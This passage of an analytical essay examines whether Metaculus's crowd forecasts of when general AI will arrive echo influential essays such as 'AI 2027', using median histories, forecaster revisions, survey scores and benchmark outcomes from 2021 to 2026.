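In 2021 his median was about 2060, roughly the same as that of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. He was deliberately giving less weight to early dates, because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to end up in AI safety. He moved to 2050 in July 2022, after he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two tests of AI models. By January 2024 he was at 2038, probably because of systems such as GPT-4 and perhaps because he had thought more about a revision by Cotra, who had moved her median to 2040.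 In mid-2024 he moved to 2035, at least in part, he thinks, because he had spent a lot of time "around people with shorter timelines". He moved to 2032 at the end of that year because of better test results than he expected and early output from his own team's model.

Lifland's case supports both the echo argument and the reply to it. Test results changed his forecast, but so did someone else's reasoning and the people he spent time with. He can't always say how much each mattered, and less reflective forecasters would probably give even vaguer answers in a survey. He also isn't typical of the Metaculus pool, since few people who forecast AGI there do it for a living and work among others who do.

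The clearest sign that Metaculus users paid attention to "AI 2027" is that Metaculus built questions out of it. In June 2025 ChristianWilliams (2025), in *Forecast AI 2027*, invited LessWrong readers to forecast the scenario's main milestones, and thanked the AI Futures team for its input on the questions. The series has 16 questions on Metaculus. Manifold has a similar market, Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*

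Some of the people who wrote "AI 2027" have also been involved with Metaculus. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, brought many people to Metaculus through his annual contest, and Lifland has ranked high on a Metaculus leaderboard. Where the essay and the median agree, it could be partly because the same people contributed to both.

None of this shows that forecasters believed the scenario. Both sites asked whether its milestones would happen, which left people free to say no. At one point Manifold's traders gave only a 9% chance that China's Communist Party would nationalise AI research, one of those milestones. Turning an essay into questions that can resolve seems like the best thing a forecasting site could do with it, but it also directs attention to the essay's scenario. Someone who spends an evening on 16 questions about one scenario will find it easier to imagine than scenarios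 nobody has written up.

On the general AI page, forecasters can list "key factors" and vote on their importance. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a stored copy of the page from 26 February 2026, shows eight factors. A war between China and Taiwan has the most votes, followed by strong American regulation. None is an essay, which is unsurprising because the feature seems designed for events.

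### The median before and after

If the essays set the date, the median should have moved towards 2027 when they appeared. Metaculus keeps a daily record, but most of the publicly available data comes from occasional copies of the page and figures recorded by other sites. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a median of April 2030 in February 2025, two months before "AI 2027". *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an occasionally updated explainer, has figures for June 2024 and July 2025. The last column lists some of the new developments around the time of each reading or since the previous one.

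| Reading | Community median, general AI | Recorded by | New essays, data and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder | GPT-4 |
| June 2024 | 2031 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* | "Situational Awareness", GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | Metaculus | o1 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus | o3 announced, DeepSeek's R1 |
| July 2025 | 2033 | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* | METR's graph, "AI 2027", o3 released |
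| August 2025 | July 2032 | Metaculus | GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | mid-2033 | Metaculus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki | |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus | many new models |

"Situational Awareness" had no visible lasting effect on the median forecast. The median was in 2031 a year before Aschenbrenner published the essay, still in 2031 the month he published it, and at the very start of 2032 six months later. The forecast could have jumped briefly between readings.

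Before 2026, the median's biggest jump towards an earlier date was 21 months, in the two months before February 2025. "AI 2027" can't have caused it, because it wasn't out yet. The obvious cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes how o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models of this kind, made early dates fashionable throughout the AI world. But in January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that his company was turning its attention to superintelligence, and by April the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A forecaster who moved to 2030 that January could have been responding to o3 or to Altman, and we can't tell which from the median.

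After "AI 2027", the median moved later, which counts against the echo argument. By July it had moved by about three years. Between the February and August readings, the lower quartile went from October 2026 to November 2027, and the upper quartile from April 2038 to December 2041. If many forecasters had moved their peaks to 2027, the lower quartile should have stayed where it was or moved earlier. The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, doesn't show a jump either. Its median moved less than two months, from 11 December 2026 in December 2024 to 3 February 2027 the following June.

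This is decent evidence that the crowd doesn't simply adopt the date in the latest famous essay, but weaker evidence that the essay had no effect, because the median might have moved later still without it. Forecasters had reasons to move later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The median was already at 2033 in July, so the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 that August, often blamed for the change of mood, can't explain it.

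The pool of forecasters also changed, growing from 1,499 in February to 1,741 in August. Under Metaculus's recency formula, the newest 242 forecasts in a pool of that size carry about 95% of the weight. If the newcomers made most of the recent forecasts, the median could have moved two years without any of the February forecasters changing their minds. Publicity for "AI 2027" may have attracted some of the newcomers, and if they strongly disagreed with the essay, it might have pushed the date later.

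Small movements in the table do not need explaining. The median was in 2033 in July 2025, back in mid-2032 in August, and in mid-2033 again by October. Cotra's revision in August 2022 shows how easily a noisy series can fit opposite explanations. She moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, while over the same weeks the Metaculus median moved from 2036 to 2043. Forecasters could have ignored her, since their median moved in the opposite direction, or anchored on her date, since their median moved toward 2040 before passing it. Anchoring implies a clear prediction only when the essay's date is far from the median, as it was with "AI 2027".

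### When the authors changed their minds

The median's move away from 2027 looks like weaker evidence of independence because the "AI 2027" forecasters were moving in the same direction. The next table compares their medians for AGI, as AI Futures Project lists them, with the crowd's. They define AGI differently from Metaculus, so the changes are more informative than the levels.

| Period | Metaculus median | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
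|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February to April 2025 | April 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | 2033, then July 2032 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| October to November 2025 | mid-2033 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January to February 2026 | April 2033 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

From early 2025 to early 2026, all three dates moved later by two and a half to four years. We would see this shift whether forecasters were following the authors or everyone was following the news.

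The timing slightly favours the view that the crowd responds to news rather than to prominent essays. In early 2025 the crowd brought its forecast forward by nearly two years, while Kokotajlo, the best known of the authors, pushed his back by a year. In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported that he had delayed his forecast, though his team said they garbled the details. By then the Metaculus median had been in 2033 for months, and its next large move was towards earlier dates. The crowd again moved first in the spring. Its median had reached September 2032 by 15 March, and the authors announced their own earlier dates on 2 April. However, that seven-month shift is within the series' normal variation, and Kokotajlo posts his views online well before they reach a formal update, so an attentive forecaster could already have known them.

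The authors' reasons for changing their dates offer a sharper test than the dates themselves. Some changes followed public events, such as new METR measurements, while others came from the authors' own modeling. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 partly because his team had corrected its forecasting model, and to 2035 that November because of early results from a new one. Correcting a model adds no new evidence about AI itself, so if the median moved in the week after a correction, with nothing else going on, that would strongly suggest that forecasters were relying on the authors. Monthly readings are too coarse to check this, but Metaculus's daily record is detailed enough.

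FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, made a wider comparison. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots forecasts by 13 named people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself at four dates between 2023 and April 2026. It includes people who had published at least two forecasts, with some range of uncertainty, of when something close to AI doing most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans would happen.

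Most of these forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, though some, such as Tamay Besiroglu, did not. Over 2025 many moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved their dates earlier.

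The unanimity is striking, but the comparison is rough. FutureSearch concedes that calling some of these definitions the same is "a bit of a stretch", and it grouped the forecasts under four dates, so a change made in January 2026 can appear under late 2025. It also chose people it believed had the best track records. The 13 people on the chart are not all independent of each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote "AI 2027" together, and Nikola Jurkovic worked with Lifland on an argument that helped change Kokotajlo's date. In August 2025 Kokotajlo announced a later median after what he called a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who is also on the chart. Even the dissenters may not be independent, since Besiroglu founded a company with Ege Erdil, who is on the chart too.

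### Common evidence or common opinion leaders?

The forecasts may have moved together because forecasters respond to the same events. When a new model does something surprising and METR measures it, people who are paying attention adjust in the same direction without being told how. It may also be that a few respected people decide what the events mean and the rest follow.

The difference matters to an outsider because agreement among people who each examined the evidence is worth more than agreement among followers.

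The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which didn't recruit its members through essays, provides some evidence for the first reading. Among experts who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters changed more, with their most common answer going from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". It seems unlikely that a few bloggers moved the panel's economists and industry leaders, as well as its AI specialists, within nine months.

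Practitioners changed their minds for their own reasons, too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. Karpathy uses the tools every day, so he didn't need an essay to change his mind. But he is an opinion leader himself, and many people will have heard about his change of mind before they tried an agent. Because people encounter events and commentary on them together, it is hard to separate their effects on forecasts.

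Forecasts would move differently depending on whether forecasters follow opinion leaders or react to the same news in two situations: when an influential opinion appears without news, like Lifland's corrected model, and when opinion leaders are slow to discuss news. Metaculus could also ask forecasters which essays they had read and compare how far their dates moved after a big release. If people who had never read "AI 2027" moved their dates as far as those who had, following its authors would explain little of the movement.

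November 2026 provided a promising test. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave this as the main reason for moving their forecasts sharply earlier. They now think an AI able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The Metaculus median of November 2030 predates their post. Whether the crowd moved before the post or only after it would show whether it was responding to METR's evidence or following the authors. Metaculus records when each person forecasts, so it could check this, provided the gap between METR's estimate and the post was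 long enough for people to respond.

The evidence seems to drive most of the large movements, since the largest one before 2026 preceded "AI 2027" and the median then moved away from the essay's date. The essays may have more influence over how people convert evidence into years, which the series can't show. A forecaster who moves when METR publishes, but always by extending METR's line to a threshold taken from "AI 2027", is responding to evidence but still shares its authors' mistakes.

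### The source that has read every essay

Language models are now another common source for forecasters, who can consult them in private. If many forecasters ask the same model for a probability, they will share its mistakes. Spiro tested for this on Metaculus, in the same study that found three older models made very similar errors.

To see whether the errors had spread to people, Spiro took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. For each one he compared the last community forecast before that November with the first one after the start of the following February, then checked whether it had moved towards the models' answer. It had, slightly, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models are often right, and a crowd that learns as time passes will also move towards the right answer. So Spiro ran a regression that accounted for both:

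change in the crowd's forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient b measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any extra movement towards the models. The estimate of b was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate of c was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. At that estimate, if the models were 20 points above the crowd, the crowd would have moved about half a point towards them for reasons unrelated to the truth, but the real figure could easily be zero. The community's forecasts also did not vary any less across questions than before.

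Spiro rightly calls this a failure to detect an effect, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting one as small as it estimated. Detecting it reliably would have taken about 500 questions. A more basic problem is that GPT-4o and the other models in the study didn't exist in February 2023, so forecasters could not have consulted them. The test works only if ChatGPT's first version made similar mistakes, which is plausible, but Spiro didn't check.

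The study's other comparison is more relevant to the echo argument, though it rests on very few questions. Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared where people and models tended to be too high or too low. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the crowd put the chance of a yes too high by 25 percentage points on average, and so did the models. The models had probably absorbed the habits of the people whose writing they were trained on, since the public barely had access to any models to copy. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but the later group had only eight technology questions, so the change could be chance.

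These results come from a time when forecasters had little reason to defer to AI models. In Spiro's data, the crowd beat the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), specialised AI forecasters had equalled or beaten top humans on ordinary forecasting questions by November 2026, and general models were about six months behind. A careful forecaster in 2026 might well ask a model about AGI and sensibly take its answer seriously. But the model has probably learned from "Situational Awareness", "AI 2027" and years of argument about both, so even a forecaster who has read neither essay may be relying on a summary of them.

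## Does the record show a shared error?

Forecasters who copy each other, read the same essays or ask the same chatbot could easily make the same mistake. Resolved questions can show whether they do. A shared error will make the crowd's median miss in the same direction on question after question, however many people answer, whereas mostly independent errors should leave it too high on some questions and too low on others.

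Suppose a crowd forecasts scores on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. An unbiased median is as likely to be too low as too high, so if the ten results were unrelated, the chance that all ten medians would be too low or all ten too high would be 1 in 512. But AI results are related, because one better training method can raise all ten scores in the same year. If the errors on any two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide only as much evidence as about 1.8 independent benchmarks, by the same formula used for correlated forecasters. A run of misses in one direction therefore shows that forecasters were wrong together about that year, but we would need several such years to show that they always lean that way.

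Even then, a shared error supports the echo argument only if people outside the AI-safety community were less wrong.

### Metaculus's AI questions up to 2023

A July 2021 study looked at all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus, of which 64 had resolved in a usable way. Of those 64, 41 asked whether a development would happen by a given date. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions unrelated, there would have been a 2.5% chance of a result that low. AI questions are related, so the true chance was higher. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) calls this weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

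On the 16 numerical questions, the forecasters shared a different problem, overconfidence. The range holding the middle half of the crowd's probability should have contained about eight of the outcomes, but it contained only two. A search for misses in one direction would not detect this error, because eight outcomes pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower.

Metaculus published its own analysis of its AI forecasts in spring 2023, after a critic described their record as close to chance. It reported a community Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. For 88 questions about a number or date, it used a related score that treats each forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts (will the result be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096 on these, while spreading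 the probability evenly over the range would score 0.172.

So the crowd knew something, though an evenly spread curve is easy to beat. Its score of 0.207 on AI questions is much worse than the 0.11 to 0.13 it gets across all subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder. It also ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and luck alone produced a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, which is a fair answer to the charge that the crowd was guessing.

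A Brier score doesn't help with the question of shared error, because it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 70% chance scores 0.29, and so does a forecaster who gave each one 30%.

Prieto checked whether Metaculus forecasts about AI tended to err in one direction. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. Prieto scored the platform's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, and found no such tendency across the 69 questions overall. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the worst misses on computing power came from a temporary jump in the price of graphics chips, so Prieto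 gives less weight to the overestimates.

Prieto also found that crowds, which ranged from 25 to 100 people, weren't more accurate when they were larger. If errors were independent, the average of 100 forecasts should miss by half as much as the average of 25, which ought to be visible even in a small sample. If errors had a correlation of 0.1, the larger crowd's average should miss by only about a tenth less, which would be very hard to see in 69 questions. The result therefore fits a shared error better than independent ones, although popular questions may also have been harder.

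Most of the questions behind these results resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, when AI companies were smaller and far fewer people were forecasting their progress.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

The best recent test is a survey by AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. The respondents are similar to the people whom critics of the Metaculus median have in mind, though the survey wasn't a Metaculus tournament.

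According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The term means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes these views as fairly common in the AI-safety community.

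If that community exaggerates the speed of AI, these people should have expected too much of 2025.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
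| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Revenue grew to nearly twice what they expected, and the public worried much less than they expected. They also underestimated OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. They gave a 30% chance that its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened. (They gave 60% and 65% to increases in the ratings for hacking and for acting autonomously, and both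 rose.)

The community's forecasts have not consistently run ahead of events or behind them. They were most clearly overexcited about public opinion, where people who think about AI all day assumed that others would start to as well.

Some of the errors share a source in the survey itself. Its starting figure for the three companies' combined revenue was $4.7 billion, which included an August 2024 number for OpenAI. By December the total was closer to $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure could therefore account for around 40% of the miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Respondents also read that the best score on Cybench was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Adding the 27 points they expected to the correct figure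 gives 72%, halfway between their forecast of 62% and the outcome.

Like the doctors with the misleading pregnancy test, several hundred people went wrong together without copying anybody.

The FrontierMath forecast is also less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 24%, twelve times the previous best. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The news had moved the later respondents together and slightly too far. The overall median of 40% was accurate partly because a third of the answers came before the announcement.

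### Early and late dates, same score

The most useful result comes from Epoch AI, which compared the benchmark scores of respondents who dated high-level machine intelligence to 2030 or earlier with those of respondents who gave a later date. The two groups scored about the same. The early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance 39% of the time.

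They didn't tie by making the same forecasts. People with early dates tended to predict higher benchmark scores, which should have helped them on Cybench and hurt them on SWE-bench Verified. The staff of the AI Futures Project show the pattern in miniature. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did especially well on Cybench, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen did worst on RE-Bench, where both expected too much. Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. (Eli Lifland, who helped to run the survey, chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved, so he stayed off the public leaderboard.)

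A year of benchmark results couldn't show which group's date was better, because the two groups were equally accurate. The same post points out that the respondents had a median date of 2030 and were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for 2030. The same reasoning would also put AI on course for the late group's later dates.

The comparison covers a narrow range of opinion, though. Since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, most of the late group must have expected it in the 2030s. The tie is weak evidence about people who expect it in 2070, because hardly any of them answered. They might have predicted benchmark scores much less accurately, or they might have predicted the same scores and thought them unimportant.

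### Who underestimated 2026

By autumn 2026 there were more forecasts to score, from a wider range of people. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the heads of AI companies. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and his rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen.

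Todd isn't a neutral judge. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, he scored his own forecasts as well as others', and he chose which predictions to discuss. His figures for the company leaders are the hardest to check, because interview remarks seldom include both a date and a probability. Many of the other figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025, and some of these can be checked against the institute's own pages.

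| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | Median expert: 14%. Todd: 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
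| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

A model reached the panel's programming forecast unusually soon. The experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and their median forecast was that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that GPT-5.2 had reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. Either way the experts were far too low, but a commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the test was small. It had 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and the experts expected only about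 three more to be solved from 2026 to 2030, so one lucky model could beat their forecast.

The forecast for longer software tasks came closer. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI reached that in April. The starting figure was an hour and a half when the panel's survey opened in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That was above the public's forecast and slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters, but almost eight months of the year remained.

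Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize.) According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The experts on the panel were closer. Their white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a median probability of 60% that AI would solve one, or help to solve one, by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, though probably few of the experts expected it so soon. Todd had put the probability of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

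He offers two explanations for his own misses, both reasonable mistakes that many people could easily make independently. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a test where scores have been doubling, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but the first gain looks trivial.

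Correcting the forecasts once may not be enough. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey and was among the best-informed forecasters, predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. The best measured figure was then about five hours. In February a new model reached roughly twelve, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks after her forecast, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

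### Did outsiders do better?

An older tournament gives the cleanest comparison between specialists and people chosen only for forecasting skill. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and the trends behind them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by 2025. Four of them concerned AI. Three were about benchmarks, and the fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for school students. It did so in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

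General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The shared underestimate was specific to AI, and it was larger among the people with weaker ties to the field.

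On short-run questions about AI, outsiders' forecasts were less accurate than the community's. This counts against the echo argument, which holds that a small community talks itself into early dates while outsiders remain sensible. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey, many of whom expected human-level AI within five years, were roughly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue.

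The evidence from Metaculus itself is thinner, and some of it points the other way. Metaculus also ran AI Digest's question about FrontierMath. When 15 people had answered, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a community median of 65.7%, with the middle half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%, entirely above the outcome of 40.7%. The median had fallen to 42.4% by the last estimate, with 22 forecasters, but much of the year's news had probably come out by then.

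In 2026 a larger crowd of 118 forecast how many entries on FrontierMath Open Problems, a list of unsolved research problems, AI would have solved by 1 May. Metaculus resolved the question as "1 or fewer". The crowd's forecast was decent, with about 63% on that answer, 29.3% on two and 8.1% on more than two. Because the right answer was the lowest option, the crowd could only err by expecting too much progress.

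Lifland and Kokotajlo graded "AI 2027" and found that it had also predicted faster progress than occurred. But by Todd's figures it underestimated revenue. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters did share an error in 2025 and 2026, mostly by expecting too little. The exceptions come disproportionately from people close to the AI-safety community, which gives the charge of exaggeration a little support. But those exceptions are a scenario that its authors never offered as their median forecast and two small Metaculus questions, which are weak evidence compared with the rest. A critic can still say that the crowd's errors are correlated, but the evidence that they lean towards hype is much weaker.

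The forecasters have seen the same results as everyone else, and the Metaculus date for general AI moved more than two years earlier between October 2025 and October 2026, so the AGI median already includes some of the correction for this error. It's hard to say how much more correction is needed. Todd thinks his own forecasts improved once he had noticed his mistakes, but Cotra's needed correcting again within weeks.

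### From a benchmark to a date

Someone can forecast next year's benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive, because the date depends on how much progress is still needed as well as on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's example is the disagreement between Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that AGI is several decades away. They disagree less about how quickly scores will rise than about what high scores mean. If both correctly predicted the same scores for 2027, neither would have a reason to concede.

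Some new evidence supports Erdil's side of that argument. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, so they tend to choose tidy ones with clear instructions and a definite right answer. Most jobs include a lot of work that isn't like that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google had released about the use of AI in their own research. He converted Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks into METR's measure and estimated that on 1 September the best AI should have completed 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. His central estimate for real work inside OpenAI was about twelve minutes, so the benchmark figure was 133 times as long.

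The ratio is uncertain. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed, not measured, and when Naam matched each company's figure to the model it was using, OpenAI's gap shrank from 133-fold to 33-fold. He also discusses the objection that some real tasks in the data may have been impossible for anyone. But even a tenfold gap would matter. If the length of task AI can do doubles every five months, a tenfold gap takes about seventeen months to close, and a 33-fold gap takes a little over two years. Those estimates assume that AI improves as fast on real work as on benchmarks, and Naam's data suggest that its progress on real work has been slower.

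The best reply is revenue, which outran the forecasts of nearly everyone, including people who expected AGI very soon. Customers pay for AI because it helps with real work, or because they expect it to, and companies would be unlikely to pay $100 billion a year for systems that could only pass tests. Still, an AI that is not close to replacing a programmer can be worth a great deal to one who checks its work every ten minutes. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd, who shared that expectation, says they were right.

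The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check on whether short-run accuracy is related to long-run views. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold noticeably different views from the least accurate quarter, so nobody could use the scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. The result concerns the risk of catastrophe, not when AGI will arrive, and it covers only 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons. But it agrees with the tie in the AI Digest survey, which had different participants.

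A record of forecasts made many years ahead would help, but there is hardly any. In an older set of 46 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, only 13 had a forecast from a year before they resolved, and one had a forecast from three years before. On those 13, the community's Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Thirteen questions are too few to show that the community forecasts badly, or to support a forecast about 2030, let alone one whose upper quartile is in 2036.

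Questions that ask for a date pose another problem, because the questions whose events happen early resolve first. If a hundred such questions all had a median of 2040 and were all forecast perfectly, a handful would have resolved by 2026, every one of them much earlier than its median, and the crowd would look far too cautious. The other 95 or so couldn't yet count in its favour. In the study from July 2021, seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, six of them early. The author suspected this effect and checked the unresolved questions too. Of five events that the community had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had.

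The next large batch of long-range forecasts comes due in 2030, when more questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

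## How far should an outsider move towards the median?

Suppose a reader guesses that AGI will arrive in 2050, and the Metaculus median is almost twenty years earlier. The reader could adopt the crowd's date, ignore it, or choose a date in between, and people who know forecasting well have defended each option.

### Better than a newspaper column

The modest case for the median is that most people have nothing better to go on. One forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum trusted their own AGI dates more than Metaculus's because they had thought through the arguments, but on a topic they knew little about, they would trust Metaculus over their Twitter feed or a *New York Times* opinion piece. That seems right, since a columnist is one person who seldom gives a probability and is almost never scored. But it doesn't settle how far the median should move someone who already has a view.

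The forecaster's opponent rejected even the modest case, arguing that nobody has shown that crowds can forecast events this far off, let alone one with no base rate. If the column and the median are both noise, the opponent said, neither is worth anything. The opponent compared the problem to forecasting monthly American employment figures, which no pool of economists can predict well. Another critic thought the median was no better than a coin flip at predicting which of two periods AGI would arrive in.

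The forecaster replied that careful thought had worked before. They remembered dinner parties around the start of 2019 where LessWrong users discussed whether a system that predicts text might grow into a general intelligence, an idea most of the world hadn't considered. But people are less likely to remember the dinners where everyone backed the wrong idea. Still, the sceptical argument proves less than it seems to, because nobody has shown that a lone reader can forecast AGI either. Someone who accepts the argument should distrust their own forecast of 2050 as much as the crowd's date, and end up with a very wide range.

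### Shallow forecasts and deep models

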